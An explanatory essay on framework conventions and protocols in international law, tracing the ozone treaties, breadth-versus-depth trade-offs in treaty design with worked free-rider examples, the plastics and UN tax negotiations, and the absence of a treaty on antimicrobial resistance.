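# Framework conventions and protocols as a way to govern slowly worsening global risks

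## How framework conventions and protocols work

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, principles, institutions and procedures for dealing with a shared problem, and leaves most of the specific duties to later agreements. These are usually protocols, which are further treaties under the convention that bind only the states that ratify them. Governments have used this method mainly in environmental law, including for the ozone layer (the 1985 Vienna Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol) and the climate (the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, or UNFCCC, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol). They later used it for tobacco, in a 2003 World Health Organization convention. The label itself has no legal force. Matz-Lück points out in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (2009) that international law has no definition of a framework convention and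 no fixed model for one. The ordinary law of treaties applies, so a framework convention is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible than any other agreement.

Most of the problems that governments address through framework conventions and protocols get worse slowly. Harm builds up over years from many small contributions. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, smokers fall ill decades after they start, and each use of an antibiotic helps resistant bacteria spread. The costs of acting fall early, on industries and taxpayers who can complain about them, while most of the benefits come later and often go to other people. No single event forces a decision the way an invasion or a bank run does, so a government can nearly always delay for another year with little visible harm.

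### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A government can help negotiate a treaty, approve its text and sign it, yet still have almost no obligations under it. According to the *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024), governments fix the wording when they adopt the treaty, either at a conference called for the purpose or at a meeting under an existing treaty. They then sign it, which is largely symbolic. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signing shows a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

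A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. Most governments first need the approval of a cabinet or parliament, and then send a formal document to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that missed the period for signing can accede instead, with the same effect. Either way, the state becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it. The European Union is also a party to many environmental treaties.

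Even then, the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, usually a set time after a set number of ratifications. Negotiators choose that number, which was seven for the Ramsar Convention on wetlands and 30 for the biodiversity convention. The Paris Agreement on climate needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Most environmental treaties forbid reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from a particular clause, so a government must accept the whole text or stay out. A government that joins can usually leave later. Under the ozone convention, a party may give notice after four years and is out a year later, and a party that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols.

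A treaty in force has standing institutions. The conference of the parties (COP) is the regular meeting at which the parties review the treaty and can develop its rules. The secretariat is the permanent staff that arranges the meetings and compiles the parties' reports, but it has no authority to interpret the treaty. COPs mostly work by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no party formally objects, so a single objector can hold up many decisions. The UNFCCC's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), a survey of existing treaties by the climate secretariat, found that many of them provide for votes but that parties ordinarily decided by consensus.

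### What a framework convention contains and omits

*A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2008) lists what a framework convention usually contains. The convention defines the problem it covers, states an objective, and sets out principles, such as precaution or special consideration for developing countries, to guide later rules. It also creates or names the institutions that will carry it out and sets the procedure for adding rules. Duties to act tend to be general, but duties to do research, exchange information and report can be quite demanding. For instance, every party to the UNFCCC has to publish and update an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions.

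Framework conventions usually lack numerical targets and deadlines. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (online copy, Centre for International Law, 1985) is a clear example. Article 2 obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer. They must control activities "should it be found" that these do harm or are likely to, and only in accordance with their means and capabilities. The articles on research are much longer, and an annex covers laboratory studies, satellite measurements and the training of scientists. The annex also lists chemicals thought to affect ozone, including methane, carbon dioxide, water and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Convention does not require any party to cut any of them. Laura Ivers, in an article for the UN's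 Food and Agriculture Organization, describes such treaties as agreements among governments "to remain concerned with the situation", on the understanding that precise commitments will follow.

### Five ways to add duties later

The procedures in the original convention determine how states can add those commitments later. Five procedures are in common use, and they differ most in how much new consent each state must give.

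| Route | What it changes | Must a state ratify again? | Can a state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Adds a separate treaty with its own duties | Yes | Yes, by not joining |
| Annex | Adds lists or technical detail, and in some treaties actual rules | Usually no | Usually yes, by written notice before a deadline |
| Amendment | Rewrites the convention or a protocol | Usually yes | Yes, by not ratifying, or by objecting where silence counts as consent |
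| Adjustment by vote | Changes limits that already exist | No | No, short of leaving the treaty |
| COP decision or guideline | Settles how parties carry out existing duties | No | Seldom an issue, since most decisions are not binding |

A protocol goes through all the stages of treaty-making again, from adoption to entry into force. Under the Vienna Convention, the secretariat must circulate a draft six months before the COP meets to adopt it. Only parties to the Convention may join a protocol, and only those that join may take decisions about it. Because states join each protocol separately, willing states can act on one part of a problem without waiting for the rest. The parties to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, for example, made separate protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Separate membership also lets the states whose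 conduct matters most stay out.

Annexes suit material that goes out of date quickly. The Vienna Convention limits them to scientific, technical and administrative matters. A new annex takes effect six months after the depositary circulates it for every party that has not refused it in writing, so a government that does nothing is bound, unlike under ratification. Some treaties put far more into their annexes. The UNFCCC survey cites MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which has its detailed rules on oil, sewage and garbage in annexes. It also cites the whaling convention, whose members can change a schedule of hunting rules by a three-quarters vote that binds everyone who does not object in time. The climate convention cannot put such rules in its annexes, which may contain only lists, forms and other descriptive material.

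Amendments are slower because they must be adopted and then ratified. The parties to the Vienna Convention must first try for consensus, and may then adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote (two-thirds for an amendment to a protocol). The same fraction of the parties must ratify the amendment before it enters into force. It then applies only among those that have ratified it, so two versions of one treaty can be in force at once. In December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted the Doha Amendment, which set a second round of commitments for 2013 to 2020. It needed 144 acceptances and, by the dates that Kulovesi and colleagues give, entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. A few agreements avoid the wait by treating silence as consent, as the Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution does for certain amendments.

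An adjustment removes the wait. The parties change an existing limit by a decision that binds all of them, including any that voted against it. They can do this only because every party accepted the power when it ratified the treaty that contains it.

COP decisions and guidelines settle most routine matters, such as the form of national reports or what a vague phrase means in practice. Their legal status is more complicated than the table shows. Kulovesi and colleagues report wide agreement among lawyers that a decision can bind where the treaty specifically authorises it, and an adjustment is a decision of this sort. Most decisions lack this authorisation. Many experts class these as soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding, or place them in a "grey zone" between law and non-law. Parties still negotiate them word by word, which suggests that governments expect them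 to matter.

### The model sequence: Vienna and Montreal

Advocates of the method usually have the ozone treaties in mind. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) traces the alarm to the mid-1970s, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherry Rowland warned that unchecked use of CFCs would deplete the ozone layer after several decades. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. That same year, three British Antarctic Survey scientists published their discovery that a hole opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

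Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol at a separate conference on 16 September 1987, before its parent Convention was in force. The Convention entered into force on 22 September 1988 (American Society of International Law, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993), and its COP first met in April 1989. A COP therefore could not have adopted the Protocol, although Kulovesi and colleagues count it among the protocols that a COP adopted. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. By then it had more than the 11 ratifications it needed, from states and organisations that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals.

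The Montreal Protocol set the numerical limits that the Vienna Convention lacked. An older consolidated text, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), still contains part of the first schedule for CFCs. Each party had to hold its consumption at the 1986 level from the seventh month after entry into force, then reduce it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used little had ten extra years. Later adjustments replaced the two reductions with steeper ones, to 25% of the 1986 level from January 1994 and to zero from January 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential. The first schedule had no cut beyond 50%, and the phase-out took effect more than two years before that cut was due.

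The Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which incorporates changes up to 2018, sets out how an adjustment now works. The parties start from a regular assessment of the science, technology and economics. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote, and the proposal passes with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries in the group with extra time and a majority of the other parties. The depositary then notifies the parties, and the new limit binds all of them six months later unless the decision sets another date. Voting seems to have been mainly a last resort, as the UNFCCC survey reported in 1996 that the Protocol's parties had decided all matters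 by consensus.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on its first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these were in force within nine months, by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). By 2018 the parties had adjusted the Protocol at seven of their meetings.

The power to make adjustments covers only the amount and timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the Protocol, which requires ratification. By 2018 they had amended it five times, to add chemicals and for other purposes. A 1997 United Nations notice describes adjustments and an amendment adopted at the same meeting that year. The adjustments were to take effect six months after the notice, while the amendment needed 20 ratifications and would apply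 only to states that ratified it.

The most recent amendment, which the parties adopted at Kigali in 2016, extended the Protocol into climate policy by covering hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had adopted HFCs in place of CFCs because they don't deplete ozone, but they trap heat strongly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. A 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Commission also says that continuous monitoring of the ozone layer played a key part in the Protocol's successive adjustments, which is some evidence that the research duties in the Vienna Convention were useful.

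The power to tighten ozone controls quickly came from the Montreal Protocol, not the Vienna Convention. Under the Protocol, a vote can tighten controls even for states that voted against the change, but only if they have ratified the Protocol. The Vienna Convention gave its own COP no such power. A framework convention can therefore have a COP, a secretariat and a procedure for adopting protocols, as the UNFCCC does, and still lack the binding vote, which was the fastest part of the ozone system.

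A weak first treaty might lead to a ratchet, in which commitments grow stronger over time and are not reversed. Abbott and colleagues describe how learning and growing trust are meant to lead states to accept the stronger commitments. The treaty might instead lead to entrenchment, in which the weak first commitments, or the institutions that grow up around them, make stronger action less likely or delay it.

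## Choosing between a broad weak treaty, a narrow strong one and a declaration

Governments that cannot agree on strict rules for everyone can begin with a framework convention, make a strict treaty among the few states that are ready for one, or have every state adopt a declaration that creates no legal duties. The choice is usually described in terms of breadth, which is how many states take part, and depth, which is how much the agreement changes what those states would otherwise do.

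### Three starting points

In *Pathways to international cooperation* (2009, first printed in 2004), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that states occasionally jump from little cooperation to a great deal, but usually get there through weaker agreements. An agreement can be strong or weak in its substance, membership and legal force. Each pathway they describe starts with an agreement that is weak in one of these respects, which its founders hope to strengthen later.

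A framework convention is legally binding and has many members but little substance, so its members have to add duties later. A "plurilateral" treaty binds a small group of states to demanding rules, and the group then has to bring in more states. A soft-law agreement, such as a declaration, can have many members and a good deal of substance, but it is not legally binding until states turn it into a treaty.

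Abbott and Snidal attribute the weak starts largely to uncertainty. A government may not know how serious the problem is, what its partners can do, or how voters and other governments will react. A weak agreement lets it limit its commitment while it learns more. They add that each route suits particular kinds of uncertainty. A plausible matching is that a framework convention helps when governments are unsure how serious the problem is, because its firmest duties concern research and reporting. A small treaty helps when they are unsure of their partners, because the founders can leave out those they don't trust. A declaration helps a government that is unsure of its parliament, because declarations need no ratification.

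Governments can also combine these approaches. The UNFCCC is a binding treaty, but it contains a non-binding aim for industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Abbott and colleagues describe another combination, in which declarations come first and a framework convention follows, and give tobacco as an example.

### Bodansky's case for the framework convention

In a 1999 briefing paper for the World Health Organization's planned tobacco convention, the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky set out the case for starting with a broad, weak treaty. Abbott and colleagues draw heavily on the paper. States can sign a framework convention while the science is still unsettled, because it does not yet impose demanding duties on them. By signing, they acknowledge that a problem may exist and make it a legitimate subject of international concern.

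The convention is then meant to produce two kinds of agreement. Research, national reports and regular meetings help governments agree on the facts, which Bodansky calls cognitive consensus. Knowing more about the harm helps governments, and the companies and campaigners who lobby them, work out where their interests lie. The same meetings may also persuade governments that they ought to act, which he calls normative consensus. The lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope go further. According to Abbott and colleagues, they think it is a mistake to begin with a demanding treaty, because many states would sign it without being committed to it.

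These arguments are most convincing where the obstacle is ignorance or mistrust. But governments can agree completely about the facts, and even about what everyone should do, and each still prefer to leave it to the others.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, or reliably make it comply. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to join and stay. This is easy when states mainly want to do what the others do, as with rules for handling emergencies at sea, but hard when each state gains from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes.

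A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose ten equal states share a problem. Acting on it costs a state 4.5 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1. A state deciding on its own would bear a cost of 4.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten acted, each would receive 10 at a cost of 4.5, a net gain of 5.5.

Suppose some of them form a treaty and its members do whatever is best for the group. Each action costs 4.5 and gives the group a benefit equal to its number of members. Four members would not act, because each action would bring them only 4, but five members would, because it would bring them 5.

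| States in the treaty | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (nobody acts) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 (the other four stop) |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | No outsiders | 9 |

The group of five is stable. A member that left would end the treaty and lose its 0.5. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 5 and would get only 1.5 as the sixth member. For the same reason, a group of six is unstable. If one member leaves, the other five will carry on, and the one that left gains 3.5, because it saves 4.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own action. The gain from leaving is the same in a group of seven or ten.

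The stable treaty therefore achieves only half of what is possible. The ten states together gain 27.5, compared with 55 if everyone acted, and the five free riders get 25 of that 27.5. It also isn't obvious which five would sign, since every state would rather be a free rider. Economists often use a version of this model in which costs and damage rise more than proportionally. In that version at most three countries join, according to *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of such models.

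To keep all ten, the treaty has to require less. Suppose each state must act at only a tenth of full strength, for a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the benefit. Each state now gains 0.55, and by leaving it would gain a further 0.35 instead of 3.5. On these figures it should still leave, but in practice some diplomatic embarrassment or the loss of a vote at the COP might be enough to keep it in. If leaving had no such consequences, a treaty could keep all ten only by requiring no more than each would do alone, which in this example is nothing. In real cases, governments would usually take some cheap steps for their own sake, and a treaty that everyone joins tends to require those and perhaps a little more.

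This broad treaty produces a total gain of 5.5, a fifth of what the group of five achieved. To match the narrow treaty, it would have to require half of full action, and a state would have to lose at least 1.75 by staying outside. Yet the five committed states would slightly prefer the weak treaty, which gives them 0.55 each instead of 0.5, because other states share the burden. This may partly explain why governments that want strong action still work hard to bring in reluctant ones.

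A penalty for staying out can change these numbers. If the members could impose a loss of more than 3.5 on any outsider, all ten would stay in and act at full strength. The Montreal Protocol included such a penalty by banning trade in ozone-depleting substances with states that had not joined. Barrett points out that under such sanctions a state wants to join once enough others have, so the difficulty becomes getting the first large group to join. Penalties are harder to organise when nobody can withhold the benefit itself from outsiders. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that each state has less reason to punish a violator as the number of members grows.

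A treaty might also depend on every country taking part. Barrett (2018) shows that, under a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than usual, countries will often do better with such a consensus treaty, even if it is "broad but shallow". The example of the ten states suggests why the duty would have to be modest. Suppose nine members threaten to stop carrying out the duty if the tenth leaves. If the duty is at full strength, each of the nine would lose 4.5 by acting on the threat, so the tenth may well not believe it. At a tenth of full strength, each would lose 0.45, which makes the threat easier to believe.

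The prospect of later negotiations can discourage investment in clean technology, but it can also help attract members. In Harstad's models, countries decide how much to invest in clean technology as well as how much to emit. A country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation it ends up with a tighter limit than countries that held back. Governments foresee this and invest less, and Harstad finds that a short-term agreement can therefore leave countries worse off than no agreement. A framework convention is somewhat different, but it also leads governments to expect further bargaining, so it may well have the same problem. On the other hand, a coalition with few members may choose a short agreement in the hope that more countries will join next time. Because short agreements are costly for everyone, this makes staying outside less attractive, and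 coalitions can grow larger than in the simple models.

### Does breadth have to cost depth?

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recounts Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would have either many members who promise little or few who promise a lot. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett (2015) asked whether the consensus of 195 states on the Paris Agreement was a breakthrough or was possible because the agreement required so little.

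In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued from the same trade-off that the most committed states should begin on their own and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified version. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. The treaty's members vote on a single limit, and the limit that the middle member prefers wins. The middle member is the sixth state if all eleven join, but the third if only the five that want the least pollution do, which makes the limit much stricter. The founders can then admit each of the other states once it is willing to accept that limit. Gilligan cites the European Community, which began with six states partly because others did not want to integrate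 their economies as far.

Gilligan objects that this result comes from assuming a single limit for every member. Many treaties, including the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, do not require all members to meet the same limit. He imagines three states around a polluted body of water, two of them keen to clean it up and one not. The two can agree on low limits for themselves and a higher limit for the third, as long as it is below what the third discharges now. Raising their own limits would not attract the third state, because it would prefer them to pollute less.

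He then works out the bargaining for five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets each state's limit at a level that will get it to sign and comply. With all five in the treaty, the proposer emits about 0.51, the other three clean states 0.11 each and the dirtiest state 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the four cleaner states exclude the dirtiest one, it goes on emitting 2, and the total rises to about 3.47. The four also emit more themselves, about 1.47 together instead of 0.84, because the fifth state no longer gives them anything in return for deeper cuts.

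This is a strong reply to the argument about a single limit, but it does not solve the free-rider problem. In Gilligan's example, the dirtiest state would be better off outside the treaty. It joins only because he assumes that no treaty can start until every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. If the ten states in the earlier example had the same rule, any refusal would leave them all without a treaty, so all ten would sign. Real treaties seldom require every relevant state to ratify. Even a treaty that did would face the free-rider problem again once it was in force and a member considered leaving.

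Tailored duties also take more work to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare one deal for everyone with separate deals for each state. A single deal has to attract the member with the highest costs, so all the other members get more than they needed, and the states that fund the incentives pay for the excess. Separate deals avoid that waste, but a hundred countries bargaining in pairs would need 4,950 negotiations. Thompson and Verdier expect the uniform part of a regime to be shallow, with extra agreements providing depth for the states that find compliance expensive. Protocols can provide some of that depth with less negotiating, because each one is a single negotiation that only some states need to join.

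The trade-off could also appear later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, raises the possibility that a regime with no trade-off at its founding becomes less effective as it admits more members, and links this to deciding by consensus. This matters for framework conventions because their founders invite nearly everyone at the start and plan to add the substance later, often by consensus. Downs uses data on 21 environmental agreements to question whether treaties that begin this way reliably deepen.

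A broader treaty can therefore be weaker either because every state has the same duty or because no state can be kept from benefiting from the others' efforts. Giving states different duties helps with the first problem. Solving the second requires that states lose something by staying outside, whether trade, money or reputation. A declaration helps least with the second problem. If all ten states in the example declared that they would act, each would still gain 3.5 by not acting, without even breaking a treaty. The case for a declaration, which governments have used for antimicrobial resistance, rests on its speed and on what it might lead to.

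### Plastics

The negotiations on a plastics treaty followed a series of declarations. *Toward a New Instrument Addressing the Full Life Cycle of Plastics* lists more than two dozen statements by ministers and international bodies, issued between 2018 and the end of 2021, that referred to or called for global action. The paper is by the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that had itself proposed a plastics convention. The statements became firmer over time. African environment ministers called for "a new global agreement" in 2019 and for a legally binding one in 2021, and Nordic ministers did the same. This is roughly what advocates of the soft-law route would expect, although the list can't show whether the earlier statements caused the later ones.

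Governments also disagreed early on about the form of a plastics agreement. In a UN expert group that met between 2018 and 2020, the Philippines proposed a binding global framework, the Nordic countries a framework agreement, and Switzerland a mixture of voluntary and possibly binding elements. By late 2021 there were two rival drafts of a negotiating mandate, both calling for a binding instrument. The draft from Peru and Rwanda covered plastic pollution in general, while Japan's dealt with plastic in the sea.

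In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly chose a binding instrument covering the full life cycle of plastic, and aimed to have it ready by the end of 2024. States have since disagreed mainly over how strong the first text should be. A large group has wanted global rules on production and on harmful chemicals and products from the start. A smaller group, including several big oil and gas producers, has wanted to concentrate on waste and leave most measures to national governments. Meetings in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without an agreed text.

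Gilligan's argument applies to only part of this dispute. Limits on production can differ from country to country, so a reluctant producer could in principle accept a looser one. A ban on a particular chemical or a standard for packaging works best if it is the same everywhere, so the least willing members are likely to weaken it for everyone. Unlike the ten states in the example, the committed states could restrict trade with outsiders, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did, because plastic and plastic goods cross borders. A narrow treaty might then attract new members over time, but it would still begin without some of the largest producers, and factories could move to countries that had not joined.

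### The UN tax convention

The negotiators of the UN framework convention on international tax cooperation plan instead to write the framework and its first two protocols together. Under the terms of reference that the General Assembly approved in December 2024, the final texts are due in 2027. One protocol is about taxing income from cross-border services in a digital economy, and the other is about preventing and resolving tax disputes.

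Writing the convention and protocols together, instead of in the usual sequence, lets a government see some of the real duties before it decides whether to ratify the convention. This approach can also avoid a gap of several years in which the parties have institutions but few rules. The risk is that governments that dislike the protocols lose interest in the convention as well, so that it starts with fewer members. There are already signs of this. The Assembly approved the terms by a vote, against the opposition of several rich countries, and the United States left the talks in February 2025.

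Gilligan distinguishes between policies that a state can aim at particular countries, such as tariffs, and those that affect everyone alike, such as emissions. Tax also differs from climate because much of international tax policy is of the first kind. A government can give relief from double taxation to companies from one country and refuse it to those from another, so the members of a tax treaty can keep some of its benefits to themselves. This makes free riding easier to deter, but it also makes bilateral deals a serious alternative. Thompson and Verdier cite work by Thomas Rixen on double taxation, which found that a multilateral organisation keeps negotiating costs down but that states settle the division of revenue more easily in pairs.

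The two negotiations therefore face nearly opposite dangers. Governments in the plastics talks have sought consensus, which has let the states that object to strong rules block any text. In the tax talks, a majority may be able to finish its texts by voting, but it can't make the countries where many multinationals are based ratify them. Without those countries, a protocol on taxing multinationals would lose much of its effect.

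## Why antimicrobial resistance has declarations and no treaty

Governments have relied on declarations to address antimicrobial resistance for a decade. Antimicrobials are drugs, such as antibiotics, antivirals and antifungals, that kill microbes or stop them growing. Each use kills the microbes that the drug works on and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so the drugs gradually lose their effect. Travellers, traded food and migrating animals carry resistant microbes across borders. Yet many people cannot get the drugs they need. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit, estimated in 2025 that only about 7% of patients with one group of highly resistant infections in eight low- and middle-income countries had received suitable treatment.

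Bacterial resistance directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021, the latest year with a global estimate, and was associated with 4.7 million, according to WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026). The smaller figure counts people who would have survived if the drugs had worked on their infection, while the larger one also includes people with resistant infections who might have died even if the drugs had worked. The draft projects that resistance could cause up to 39 million deaths by 2050 without urgent action.

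### The declarations of 2016 and 2024

World leaders adopted the first political declaration on resistance at a UN meeting in September 2016. They promised to write national action plans in line with the global plan the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2015, but set no numerical targets. They also asked for a group of agencies and experts to advise them. In 2019 that group recommended an independent panel on evidence and suggested governments consider whether they needed new international instruments.

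*UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance*, a report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the 2016 meeting as an attempt to raise awareness and the 2024 meeting as an attempt to scale up action. Leaders approved the second declaration, which unlike the first included numbers, on 26 September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 7 October.

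| Commitment for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10%, from 4.95 million in 2019 | 4.71 million in 2021 |
| Have funded national action plans in at least 60% of countries | 10% of countries reported dedicated domestic funding in 2024 |
| Draw at least 70% of antibiotics for people from WHO's "Access" group, which are less likely to promote resistance | No matching figure, but a 2026 study found overuse in 72% of the countries and territories with data |
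| "Meaningfully reduce" antimicrobial use in farming (no number) | Use in animals fell by 5% between 2020 and 2022 |

Leaders also called for US$100 million to help countries start carrying out their plans, according to *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (WOAH, 2024), a joint statement by the four international organisations that deal with the problem: WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Other targets cover clean water and infection control in hospitals and clinics. An early draft included a 30% cut in farm use of antimicrobials, which negotiators replaced with the vaguer wording in the table. Khemka (2024), in *UN High-Level Meeting on Antimicrobial Resistance*, criticises the lack of specific targets for agriculture and the weak funding arrangements.

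### Funding, monitoring and the evidence panel

Governments have fallen furthest behind on funding. Almost every country has a plan for antimicrobial resistance, but only 29% have costed and budgeted theirs, according to WHO figures in Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. In December 2026 the African Union's health agency reported that about a third of African plans had costings, budgets and monitoring. Its representative told ministers, "We have plans. We have guidelines. We have frameworks," but added that they lacked dedicated funding (allAfrica, 2026).

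Monitoring is better, though it is mostly voluntary and countries largely assess themselves. In 2025, 104 countries sent data to WHO's surveillance system, and 157 contributed to WOAH's database on drug use in animals. On 23 May 2026, WHO's member states adopted the revised global action plan, which runs to 2036. It gives more weight than the 2015 plan to preventing infections through vaccination, clean water and better animal husbandry, and it repeats the 2024 target for deaths. The plan is not legally binding, and governments are only "encouraged" to set up measurable indicators. The four organisations are to allow for differences between countries. WHO's director-general will report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031.

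The four organisations launched the independent evidence panel in Abuja on 7 December 2026, seven years after the expert group recommended one. The panel's experts have not yet been selected. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that 30 will be chosen through an open call, the secretariat will be in Nairobi, and UNEP hopes to hold the first plenary in 2027. The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). Governments created the panel without a treaty, though a panel of this kind does much of what the research articles of the Vienna Convention were meant to do.

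### What a treaty would have required

Steven Hoffman, Kevin Outterson, John-Arne Røttingen and colleagues called for a binding agreement in *An international legal framework to address antimicrobial resistance* (2015). States would have to widen access to antimicrobial drugs, conserve them by preventing infections and misuse, and pay for the development of new ones. The argument for covering all three aims in one treaty is that each can undermine the others. Wider access speeds up resistance unless countries also control how people use the drugs, but controls alone leave poor patients untreated. Companies also have little reason to develop a drug that doctors will keep in reserve.

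*Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* (2020), by Susan Rogers Van Katwyk, Hoffman and colleagues, draws on the climate agreements to recommend a form for the treaty. Some duties would apply to every state, some would differ between groups of states, and some would be written by each state for itself. The treaty would also include a global goal, a regular independent review of the science, and a requirement that states regularly review their own contributions and make them more ambitious. Under such a treaty, the firmest obligations would probably be to submit plans, report on them and take part in reviews. Each country would still largely decide for itself how much to cut its use of antibiotics.

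In a companion article, *Making Use of Existing International Legal Mechanisms to Manage the Global Antimicrobial Commons* (2020), Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues looked for quicker options in treaties already in force. They identified 37 options in agreements on health emergencies, trade, patents, customs codes and hazardous chemicals. States would have to apply or revise rules that already bind them, for instance by using food-safety rules to address resistance in traded food. The article concludes that no existing agreement covers the whole problem and that governments should also pursue a dedicated treaty.

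When governments decided in 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, Wilson, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues argued that it had to cover antimicrobial resistance too. Its duties to prevent and monitor outbreaks would then have applied to resistant bacteria as well as new viruses.

### Testing the explanations

In 2015, Hoffman, Røttingen and Julio Frenk proposed a test for new health treaties. The problem should cross borders, the aim should justify binding states, the treaty should have a reasonable chance of working, and no other kind of commitment should do better. Antimicrobial resistance meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Most explanations for the lack of a treaty concern the third. In their test, a treaty's chance of working depends on whether powerful states have reasons to act and whether organised groups will press them to.

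Poorer countries have reason to fear that a treaty would limit their use of drugs that many of their people already lack. Their governments also want the means to make new medicines themselves. Disagreement over access to technology delayed even the non-binding plan of 2026. In February of that year, Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected to a clause under which companies would share technology only on "voluntary and mutually agreed" terms. The compromise refers instead to "international and national rules". Britain and Germany then said they would still interpret the clause as making sharing voluntary. Campaigners for access thought the new wording left room for compulsory licences, which let a government override a patent.

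Governments might have fought longer over the same words in a binding text, but this kind of conflict does not rule out a treaty. Climate negotiators faced a similar conflict between economic development and limits on emissions, and dealt with it by giving rich and poor countries different duties. For resistance, rich countries would probably have to pay for access to antimicrobials in return for restraint in using them, and the funding record suggests that they are reluctant to.

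One possible explanation for the lack of a treaty is opposition from farming interests. Livestock and fish farms account for most of the world's antimicrobial use, and WHO's draft plan warns that use in farming and food production could grow by 29.5% between 2019 and 2040. Health Policy Watch reports that agribusiness and vets strongly resist more open reporting and stricter guidance. The 2024 declaration fits this explanation well, since it kept numerical targets for human medicine but dropped them for farming. Even so, 71% of countries reported in 2022 that they did not use antimicrobials to make animals grow faster. Farming interests may account for the missing farm targets, but they had much less reason to block a treaty on hospital infections or on funding new drugs.

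No single international body is responsible for patients, farm animals, crops and rivers, so the same action plan had to go to separate governing bodies. WOAH (2026) records that its 183 members adopted it two days before WHO's did, and the timetable for approval by the four organisations extended into 2027. Divided responsibility slows approval, and a treaty negotiated at WHO would have less authority over farms and pollution. But it is a weak explanation on its own for the lack of a treaty, because the General Assembly can open negotiations on any subject, as it did for tax. If enough governments had wanted a treaty, they could have chosen where to negotiate it.

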